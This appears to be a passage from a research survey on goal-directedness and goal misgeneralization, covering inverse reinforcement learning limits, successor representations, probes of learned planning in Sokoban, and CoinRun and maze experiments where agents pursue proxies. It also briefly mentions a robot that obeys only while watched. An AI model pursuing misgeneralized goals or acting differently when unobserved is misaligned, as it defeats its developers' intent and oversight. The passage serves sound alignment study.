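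A defender of the split could also reply that a sensible agent takes account of its own limits. Suppose a coin behind obstacles is worth 10 to the agent, and a gem on open ground is worth 5. If the agent has an 80% chance of clearing the obstacles, trying for the coin has an expected value of 8, so it goes for the coin. If the chance is 40%, the expected value is 4, so it takes the gem. The agent's aim changes even though its utilities stay the same. Lucas made a similar point about people who adapt to a new policy. The defender can replace the simple model with one in which the agent knows its chance of clearing the obstacles, but must then derive a new prediction from that model, such as that the agent will go back to coins if someone moves the gems behind obstacles too.

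*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related experiment with real systems. It infers each language model's capabilities from its performance on subtasks, then examines how fully the model uses them in a larger task that combines those subtasks. Most models did not use their capabilities fully. The experiment compares tasks without altering the models, so it does not test joint intervention. A shortfall might also mean that combining the subtasks requires an ability that none of them measures.

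### New environments and rival models

If an agent really has a goal, we should be able to use that goal to predict what it will do in new situations. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its moves in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to any competent opponent. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore lets us predict how the first will play under the new rules, but not how the second will.

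Philosophers reached a similar view from cases in which a system never achieves its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behavior fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. The obvious way to identify the goal is to say that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but Tugby finds it hard to turn such answers into a general definition that avoids both counterexamples and triviality. A researcher studying one particular cat has an easier task, since she can release a mouse and see whether the cat chases it.

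Showing that a system adapts to new situations is not enough to establish a division between its goals and capabilities. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by how a system's policy would change when its environment changes, and acknowledges that this definition may apply to a very broad range of systems. A researcher should also predict which part will change, the goals or the capabilities. Taller obstacles, for example, should reduce how often an agent gets over them but not change which object it prefers on flat ground. The researcher has to make this prediction in advance, because afterwards she could always invent a goal that fits.

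The split should also predict better than equally complex rival models. Suppose researchers test an agent under every combination of five versions of its goal and six levels of handicap. Recording the results takes 30 numbers, but the split needs only 11: five rates of aiming at the coin and six rates of clearing obstacles. If those 11 numbers closely reproduce all 30 results, the split is a good compression in Dennett's sense, and it covers interventions as well as ordinary behavior. But a rival model with 11 numbers might do as well, such as one that describes the agent as a set of habits, each with its own trigger, direction and level of skill. Researchers could compare the two models fairly by fitting both to some of the combinations and seeing which better predicts the others.

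Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices is a test of this general kind. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier version by Orseau and colleagues, who tried it only in small grid worlds. The result can depend on the priors. Counting parameters instead doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because a single parameter can encode a complicated rule.

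There may also be no single best description of an agent. Dennett imagines two people who bet on someone's behavior using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Both make money, although they disagree about some important cases, and neither can find a pattern in the other's successes that would improve their own account. He concludes that both patterns could be real, and that the choice between them would depend on what each person needed. Similarly, it might be best to use the goal-capability split to predict how retraining will change an agent, and a model of its habits to predict what it will do tomorrow.

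## Why behavior alone does not reveal the goal

Often an observer has only a record of what an agent did. Inverse reinforcement learning methods work backward from such a record to a reward function that would explain it. Most assume that the agent maximizes its reward, apart from random mistakes. If the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is, they have to infer both its competence and its goal from the same behavior. This is impossible without further assumptions, even with unlimited data.

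### A robot that always goes right

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent by two functions. The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it represents everything between an agent's goal and its actions, including its skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so she can predict every action. She only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

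Suppose a robot in a corridor can go left or right at each step, and always goes right. It may have a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for left. It may have an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for going right and 0 for left. Or it may have an indifferent planner, which returns "always go right" for any reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything. So the robot behaves the same way whether it likes going right, dislikes it or doesn't care.

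The indifferent planner also proves the general theorem. Because it ignores the reward function, it is compatible with all of them, including one that rewards only going left. For any policy and any reward function, then, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Watching the robot rules out no reward functions at all, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce the policy. (Langosco and colleagues' devices, which follow a fixed policy and seek nothing, resemble the indifferent planner.)

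The three explanations differ in what would happen if someone replaced the robot's reward function:

| Planner | Now | New reward: 1 for left, 0 for right | New reward: 1 for right, 0 for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Goes right | Goes left | Goes right |
| Anti-greedy | Goes right | Goes right | Goes left |
| Indifferent | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |

Making both replacements would be enough to tell these robots apart. But nobody can make the replacements without knowing which part of the robot holds the reward function, and watching the robot walk doesn't reveal whether any part does.

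This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the robot achieve its goal. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half the largest possible regret. Since the robot's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function, the helper can't rule out a loss that large.

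### Does simplicity settle it?

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help when inferring a goal from behavior. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A program that outputs the simplest planner and reward function compatible with a policy needs only a short addition to output the policy itself, because it just has to apply the planner to the reward function. Another short addition turns the policy into a degenerate pair, either an indifferent planner with a reward of 0 or a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing the sign of any reward function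 and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a short addition, and it leaves the behavior unchanged. So whatever the true pair is, a pair with exactly the opposite goal is about as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not claim to prove, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. For a human, that pair would have to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone does not reveal that this effect is a mistake, while a willingness to pay more for better chocolate is a taste.

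This part of the argument is weaker, because a complex pair can still be the simplest way to generate a complex policy. For example, a table of a chess program's move in every position would be astronomically large, but a short program that searches for good moves can generate it. The shortest description of that policy may well contain something like a planner and a goal. The degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy, would then be slightly longer than the true pair. That could be enough to favor the true pair, because in the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. A pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely.

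However, a difference of 20 bits can easily depend on the programming language. The complexity of any object in two languages differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is just "0". They restrict their claim to languages that can express steps like the ones above briefly, and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The pair with the opposite goal is especially hard to exclude this way, because it could be the shorter of the two in a language whose basic operation is to minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards.

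### If the agent is known to be optimal

An observer who knows that the agent plans perfectly can infer much more about its goal, but some ambiguity remains. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can represent the same preferences. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental unidentifiability arises because the agent has not yet faced a choice where two reward functions would lead it to act differently.

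In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the trip. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, she sees that y is rewarding too. In another, she sees that the agent prefers y when it is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away. If rewards lose 20% of their value with each step of delay, and the agent stays at whichever square it reaches, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

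If the experimenter fully controls where each action leads, she needs few experiments. She offers the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the state it values most, then does the same for the state it values least. For each remaining state, she offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until she knows where the agent switches. Because she can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, she would need about 27: ten for the best state, ten for the worst and seven for the gambles.

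Behavior in a single environment reveals much less about the goal. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used only one environment was still off by more than 5 on the value of at least one square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up that uses several tasks, notes that the ambiguity remains in a single environment even if a human works alongside the machine to clarify her goal.

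No experiment can rule out that an agent's reward is the same everywhere, because every policy is optimal under such a reward. Amin and Singh set this case aside, which seems harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a much worse ambiguity. An agent that seeks the lowest total of −R behaves exactly like one that seeks the highest total of R in every possible maze. Observing the agent in more mazes reveals its goal only if the observer already knows how the agent's behavior depends on that goal.

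### Beliefs and values

Decision theorists have a similar problem with choices under uncertainty. Suppose Ann prefers a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays $100 if it stays dry. She may think the chance of rain is 0.6, or she may think it is 0.4 but expect $100 to be worth 2.25 times as much to her on a wet day, when she will need taxis. Either way, the rain ticket is worth 1.5 times as much to her as the other, because 0.6/0.4 and (0.4 × 2.25)/0.6 are both 1.5. If her utility is proportional to money on each kind of day, both explanations predict the same choice between any two bets on the weather.

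In the second account Ann has a state-dependent utility, which means that the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Let P(s) be the probability of state s and U(x, s) the utility of prize x in that state. For any positive number w(s),

P(s) × U(x, s) = [P(s) × w(s)] × [U(x, s) / w(s)].

An observer can multiply the probability of each state by a different positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the new probabilities to add up to 1, all without changing the ranking of the options. Choices therefore constrain the products of probability and utility, but not each factor separately.

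Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives a unique set of probabilities from choices that satisfy certain axioms, but only if a prize is worth the same in every state. Ann's choices would satisfy the axioms whether or not this was true of her. The same ambiguity applies to the agent that gathered too many keys in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, which might have valued keys or expected them to run short. This ambiguity is narrower than the one with planners, because it arises even for someone who makes perfect use of her beliefs. If she can also make mistakes, we can infer even less from her choices.

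### What competent behavior reveals

Behavior can still reveal a great deal about what an agent is able to do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as carrying out each step of a repair in order, or a choice between such sequences. They assume that for every goal of this kind the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

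√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals and at most 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001.

The proof works by giving the agent goals with two alternatives and seeing which one it tries to achieve. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. An experimenter tells the agent that it will pull the lever 100 times and must commit in advance to one of two results: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is low and "at most r" when r is high. If it switches at around 70, the experimenter can infer that the gate opens about 70% of the time, without ever seeing the gate.

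Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for goals one step ahead whatever these probabilities are, so an agent that is competent only at such goals gives no information about them. They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

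Richens and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Richens and colleagues infer the environment from a known policy and goal, while an observer doing inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a known policy and environment. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could excel at every goal an experimenter sets and still have any goal at all when nobody gives it one.

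Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that a less-than-optimal agent, if it is deterministic and considers only its current state and goal, must fall short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This is because small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each step has about 5% of the best possible chance at a goal with 300 such steps. They therefore certify the agent's world model one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. At a depth of 100 subgoals, their bound on the error was 0.67%, while the earlier bound was 5.31%.

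In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to use a pen and paper at uncertified ones. To certify a transition, Lu and colleagues need its true probability or a good independent estimate, so they do not rely on behavior alone. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, there is a false model of the world in which the same behavior would be competent. They don't claim to know whether such an agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a correct one.

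### Predicting an agent after a shift

Observers may not need to know an agent's exact goal and beliefs if they can predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far such prediction is possible. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximizes a known utility within some causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

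Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe which type a patient is. Two of the types naturally have good blood pressure. In training, A helps two of the five types and B helps three, so the AI prefers B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two causal models fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for these patients. In one, B would help four of the five types and A only one, while in the other, A would help four and B only two. The training data cover how patients with naturally good blood pressure respond to each treatment, but not how the others would respond if a drug improved theirs.

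An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice, but she can narrow the possibilities. The advantage the AI expects from B over A could in principle be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the training data limit this to between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases, the data are enough to predict the choice. Suppose 95% of patients had good blood pressure in training, and B helped 80% of them and A helped 50%. Even if A helped all the remaining patients once they took the drug, and B helped none of them, B would still help 76% of patients overall and A only 52.5%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

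These predictions depend on knowing what has changed. If the AI learns that the patients are different in some way but the observer doesn't know how, she can't rule out any decision. The predictions also depend on knowing the AI's utility, which is the main difficulty in goal misgeneralization. Suppose the AI has learned its own notion of health, and we know only that it counts at least 90% of truly healthy patients as healthy. The range for the expected advantage of B then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two notions relate, the range goes back to between −1 and 1.

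### Adding assumptions or evidence

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Since behavior alone can't justify these judgments, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share further assumptions, which they call normative. They do not conclude that people can never know each other's goals. One normative assumption might be that an agent's goal is whatever its behavior tends to bring about, which rules out the anti-greedy robot. This seems reasonable for a robot in a corridor, but it works less well for a person who keeps doing something she sincerely wishes she could stop.

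Another approach is to limit the planners that the observer considers. A common assumption is that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the agent and β measures how reliably it picks better actions. If an agent goes right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time, then β multiplied by the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference could be 2.2 with a β of 1, or 0.22 with a β of 10. This assumption reveals which action the agent prefers, but it can't distinguish a careless agent with a strong preference from a careful one with a weak preference. (Success rates in AI evaluations raise a similar problem.)

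The assumption is also wrong for agents that make systematic mistakes. If a chess beginner falls into the same trap in every game, an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that he likes the trap. Researchers can add specific biases to their model of the agent, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead, and infer these together with the preferences. This helps if they have chosen the right biases, but otherwise more data may only make them more confident in the wrong goal.

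The theorem leaves out evidence that researchers can get by looking inside an AI system. The robot that always goes right might contain a table of scores for its actions and a procedure that picks the highest one, or it might contain no scores at all. An engineer who found such a table could change it and see whether the robot turned around, but she would still need a reason to call those numbers its goal. Steven Byrnes raised this problem for humans in a forum discussion with Armstrong. He guessed that, in Armstrong's view, even a perfect model of someone's brain would not help without a rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in it. That seems right, but the rule doesn't have to be arbitrary. For example, the rule could be that the numbers are a goal if changing them redirects the robot without making it worse at walking.

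Finally, researchers can give one system many different goals, as Richens and colleagues do. If a robot goes to whichever room its operator names, it is not just following a habit of going right. The theorem still strictly applies, because the instruction can count as part of the state, and a reward of 1 for whatever the robot does in response to each instruction would explain all its behavior. But if the robot succeeds with 50 goals in each of 50 buildings, that explanation has to cover 2,500 combinations. An explanation with one planner, 50 goals and 50 maps is likely to be much shorter, and it also predicts what the robot will do in the next building.

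If a robot follows many different instructions, that is good evidence that it has a general ability to pursue the goals it receives. It is weaker evidence about why the robot follows them, since the robot might value obedience, expect a reward, or obey only while someone is watching. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the rewards and supervision as well as the instructions.

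## Learning systems that store goals separately, partly or not at all

Engineers who build an agent know what kinds of numbers it stores, so they can sometimes answer questions that people who only observe its behavior cannot. Some reinforcement learning agents store what they have learned about the world separately from what they have learned about reward. Others store only a mixture of the two, and one well-studied design falls in between. All of these agents can behave identically until the reward or the world changes.

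### One maze, three learners

Imagine a maze with two entrances. The west entrance leads to the west room and then to chamber X, which holds 10 food pellets. The east entrance leads to the east room, which has one door to chamber Y, with 6 pellets, and another to chamber Z, which is empty. An agent chooses an entrance, then takes two steps to reach a chamber. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, the west entrance is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1, and the east entrance is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 6, or 4.86. After enough practice, any competent learner will use the west entrance.

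A model-based agent stores one list of where each door leads and another of how much reward each chamber holds. Before it moves, the agent traces the possible routes and adds up the discounted rewards along each one. The second list serves as its goal, and an engineer could edit it without changing the first.

A model-free agent stores only a value for each action, such as 8.1 for taking the west entrance, 4.86 for taking the east one and 9 for going from the west room to X. It learns by moving each value toward the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its next action. It can choose quickly because it doesn't trace any routes. But it can't tell from 8.1 alone that there are 10 pellets two steps away, since 9 pellets one step away would give the same value. The agent has no number that stands for its goal alone or for the layout of the maze.

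Peter Dayan proposed the intermediate design, the successor representation, in 1993. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes it as a matrix M. The entry M(s, s′) is the total time that an agent starting in state s can expect to spend in state s′, with later visits counting for less. The agent stores the rewards in a separate list R, and calculates the value of a state as

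V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all states s′,

or V = MR for short. In the maze, the west entrance's row of M contains 0.81 for X and 0 for Y and Z, while the east entrance's row contains 0.81 for Y and 0 for X and Z. Multiplying by the rewards gives 8.1 and 4.86 again, without tracing any routes.

*Reward Bases*, a paper on learning from several types of reward, shows that M equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I counts the agent's current state and T contains the probability of each one-step move under its current policy. M therefore summarizes where the agent tends to go. The entry for Z is 0 because the agent never chooses that door, although it could.

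Now suppose an experimenter makes one of three changes, starting from the original maze each time. She might empty X and put the agent straight into it, so that it finds no pellets there. She might swap two corridors, so that the west room leads to Y and the east room leads to X, and let the agent explore from the rooms but not from the entrances. Or she might put 20 pellets in Z and put the agent straight into Z. In every case, the east entrance is now the better choice. The agents' next choices would be:

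| Learner | X emptied | Corridors swapped | 20 pellets in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | East | East | East |
| Successor representation | East | West | West |
| Model-free | West | West | West |

When X is empty, the model-based and successor agents replace 10 with 0 in their reward lists, and the value of the west entrance drops to 0 at once. The model-free agent still has 8.1 stored for the entrance. Even if it replaces each value completely with its latest estimate, it has to walk west twice more to correct this. The first walk reduces the value of the last step from 9 to 0, and the second reduces the value of the entrance from 8.1 to 0.

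When the corridors change, the successor agent learns new rows of M for the two rooms, but its row for the west entrance still predicts a visit to X. It needs to walk in through both entrances to correct its predictions. When the pellets appear in Z, it records the 20 pellets correctly but multiplies them by 0.

An engineer could edit the successor agent's reward list as easily as the model-based agent's. However, the rest of what the successor agent has learned describes its behavior under the old goal. It can pursue a new goal competently if its old routes suit that goal, but otherwise it has to relearn. So an agent's goals and capabilities can be separable under some changes of reward but not others, even when we know exactly where the agent stores its rewards.

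### Rats and levers

Psychologists have run tests like these on animals. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type that didn't depend on pressing. They then taught some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats.

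Because no food arrived during this test, the rats couldn't learn that pressing now produced something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned later about the food. The control group rules out the possibility that any aversion makes rats press less, and Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same in one experiment where the rats received the two foods on separate days and another where the foods alternated within each session.

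A purely model-free learner would have kept pressing as before, but a learner using the successor representation would have pressed less, as a model-based learner would. Tests of this kind can therefore make the successor representation look fully goal-directed, as Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) point out in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*.

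The value that rats attach to food also seems to be partly stored. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were then tested when less hungry. They pressed as much as hungry rats did unless they had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state and so learned what the pellets were worth to them in that state.

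Long training is thought to turn goal-directed actions into habits. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found that devaluing a food reduces lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training, and many later studies replicated this. If so, an animal's goal could start out separate from its skill and lose that separation through practice on the same task.

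More recent evidence makes this less certain. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats after a fixed or random number of presses, and goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol. Even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed less if they had just had alcohol than if they had just had sucrose, although some became less sensitive over time.

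Habits have been even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts, including some to repeat the one earlier experiment in which long training had produced habits. In that experiment, people pressed keys for M&M's and Fritos, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Long practice may sometimes merge a goal with a skill, but it doesn't always.

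### Changed rewards and changed paths in people

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people on changes like the first two in the maze. They adjusted better to changed rewards than to a changed sequence of states, as a successor representation predicts. Musial and colleagues then built a longer task that also included the third change.

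In one version, 130 people who drank little alcohol searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. Each apartment had ten states and four paths through them. Participants first made 24 trips from the starting state and learned which path led to the most cash. They then made nine trips that began partway through, and during these trips either the rewards or the connections between states changed. Finally, they made five choices from the starting state without seeing the results. In a control condition, a new reward appeared but the best path stayed the same.

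People adapted well when a reward changed on a path they had used. Musial and colleagues estimated that the odds of switching to a new path were about 1,200 times higher after a reward changed than after the connections changed. When the connections changed, people switched no more often than in the control condition, which gave them no reason to switch. A model-based agent that learned everything equally fast would have adapted to both changes, and a model-free agent to neither.

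But people also adapted when a large reward appeared somewhere they had rarely gone, like the pellets in Z. The standard successor representation can't explain this. One explanation is that people plan with a model but learn about rewards faster than about connections. Another is that they store a successor representation based on random exploration instead of on their preferred path. (The first four trips in each apartment forced them to try every path once.)

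In the maze, an agent that had learned M by choosing doors at random would have 0.405 for both Y and Z in the east entrance's row. With 20 pellets in Z, the east entrance would be worth 0.405 × 6 + 0.405 × 20, or about 10.5. That is more than the west entrance's 8.1, so the agent would go east without relearning anything. If the experimenter swapped the corridors instead, the agent would still go west.

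Musial and colleagues prefer the second explanation, partly because it fits people's choices slightly better. People also answered faster after a change in the connections (about 529 milliseconds) than after a change in reward on a familiar path (about 576), which would be odd if they were working through each route step by step. But the researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out the first one. If the second explanation is right, how easily someone can take up a new goal depends partly on how widely they explored before settling on the old one.

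It may also depend on the setting. Other participants did the same task in a virtual bar, collecting drinks instead of cash. They seemed to rely more on model-free values than people in the apartment did, whether or not they were heavy drinkers.

### A better map and the wrong reward

A model-based agent in the maze can illustrate Ngo and colleagues' warning about improving only one part of an agent. Suppose its developers want it to collect the pellets in X without disturbing the equipment in chamber Z. The agent's reward model wrongly gives Z a score of 20, but its transition model wrongly shows the door to Z as locked, so the agent goes to X and passes tests of its behavior. If engineers then correct only the transition model, the east entrance becomes worth 16.2 and the agent heads for the equipment.

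A model-free agent has no transition model to correct, so nobody could make this mistake with it. But correcting its reward would require retraining its action values and checking what else had changed.

Real agents with separate models are more complicated than the one in the maze. Ngo and colleagues discuss PlaNet, an agent that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018. Besides its transition and reward models, PlaNet learns a state model, which infers the current state from what the agent has observed and done. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, scores them with the transition and reward models, and refines the better ones.

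Ngo and colleagues say a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to certain favored outcomes. PlaNet's reward model would contain goals in this sense if it had learned robust representations of those outcomes, but they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. The reward model's inputs also depend on the state model. If engineers retrained the state model to represent the world more accurately, the reward model might score the same situation differently, even though nobody had edited it. A separate reward model makes it easier to change the goal alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the goal will stay fixed when other parts change.

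### Learned planning in Sokoban

A network might learn to plan even if nobody designed it to. Ngo and colleagues treat the extent to which this happens as an open question, but they mention some of the elements that planning requires. One is the ability to predict the results of actions. Freeman and colleagues found that networks with only model-free training in a simple car-racing game had learned to do this as a by-product.

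Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent, of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no explicit world model and performs three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more levels when given extra time to compute. This suggests planning, but complicated heuristics might also explain it.

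Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if they had evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They began with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board, so they were probably not computing the answers themselves.

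These predictions resemble a successor representation, because they describe what the agent will do under its own policy. But the agent also revises them while it computes. In individual levels, Bush and colleagues saw the agent extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and replace a route that turned out to be blocked. When they gave the agent 15 extra ticks by keeping it still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behavior steadily improved.

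The researchers tested whether the plans affected the agent's behavior by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added to its activations the pattern that a probe associated with never using the squares on the short route, and a pattern for setting off along the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For the agent's own path, the interventions succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, while random patterns of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34%. For the path of a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

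This is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans, though the evidence is weaker for boxes, especially in the first layer, where the comparison is 56% to 32%. The evidence also goes further than Richens and colleagues' proof, which leaves open whether an agent plans with its world model. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

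The interventions by Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the plan in this network can change while the goal stays the same. The opposite test would change the reward, for example by rewarding the agent for pushing boxes into corners, and measure how much of its planning remains. If the agent soon began to extend routes backward from the corners, its planning would be a general skill that could serve a new goal. If it had to relearn planning from scratch, the search they found would be tied to getting boxes onto targets, even though it looks like a general method.

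## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

The experiments that first demonstrated goal misgeneralization changed the trained agent's surroundings, but not the agent itself, to see where it would go. Later researchers edited an agent's network directly, or trained agents on one goal and then on another. Bush and colleagues changed a Sokoban agent's route by editing its internal plans.

### Coins, cheese and gems

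Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The variety of levels matters because agents that train on too few tend to memorize sequences of moves and become incompetent as soon as anything changes. In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level after the researchers moved the coin, and it had to get past enemies and obstacles to get there.

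Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents on levels where the coin was sometimes somewhere other than the end. Moving it in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it now and then, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them. The researchers also counted deaths and runs where the agent got stuck, but only on levels like those in training, so these counts don't show whether moving the coin also made the agents clumsier.

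In a maze game, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even if the cheese was somewhere else. Another mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed anywhere in the maze. When it was tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the developers wanted the mouse to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training didn't favor either interpretation.

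The game with keys and chests differs from these because collecting keys was not a perfect substitute for opening chests, even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

The check of the formal definition on a small grid also included a walker that reached the goal wherever it was. Its probability of being an agent was 0.9999, the same as for the walker that kept going to the old location. The calculation therefore distinguishes walkers that pursue something from walkers that don't, but only the low reward shows that a walker is pursuing the wrong thing.

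### An actor and a critic that disagree

All the video game agents learned with an actor-critic method. The actor is the part of the system that chooses moves. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current position, and the learning algorithm uses these estimates to determine whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. In CoinRun, both parts learned from the same levels and the same reward.

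Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had been steering toward the highest estimate, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

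Training with a single reward produced an actor that moves right and a critic that assigns high value to being at the wall. This challenges the idea that each agent has one goal. The actor alone determines what the agent does after training, so we could say that the agent's goal is to move right. But a researcher who searched the system for a stored goal might find the critic first and wrongly predict that the agent would stop at the wall. If training resumed, the critic's estimates would again affect how the actor changes.

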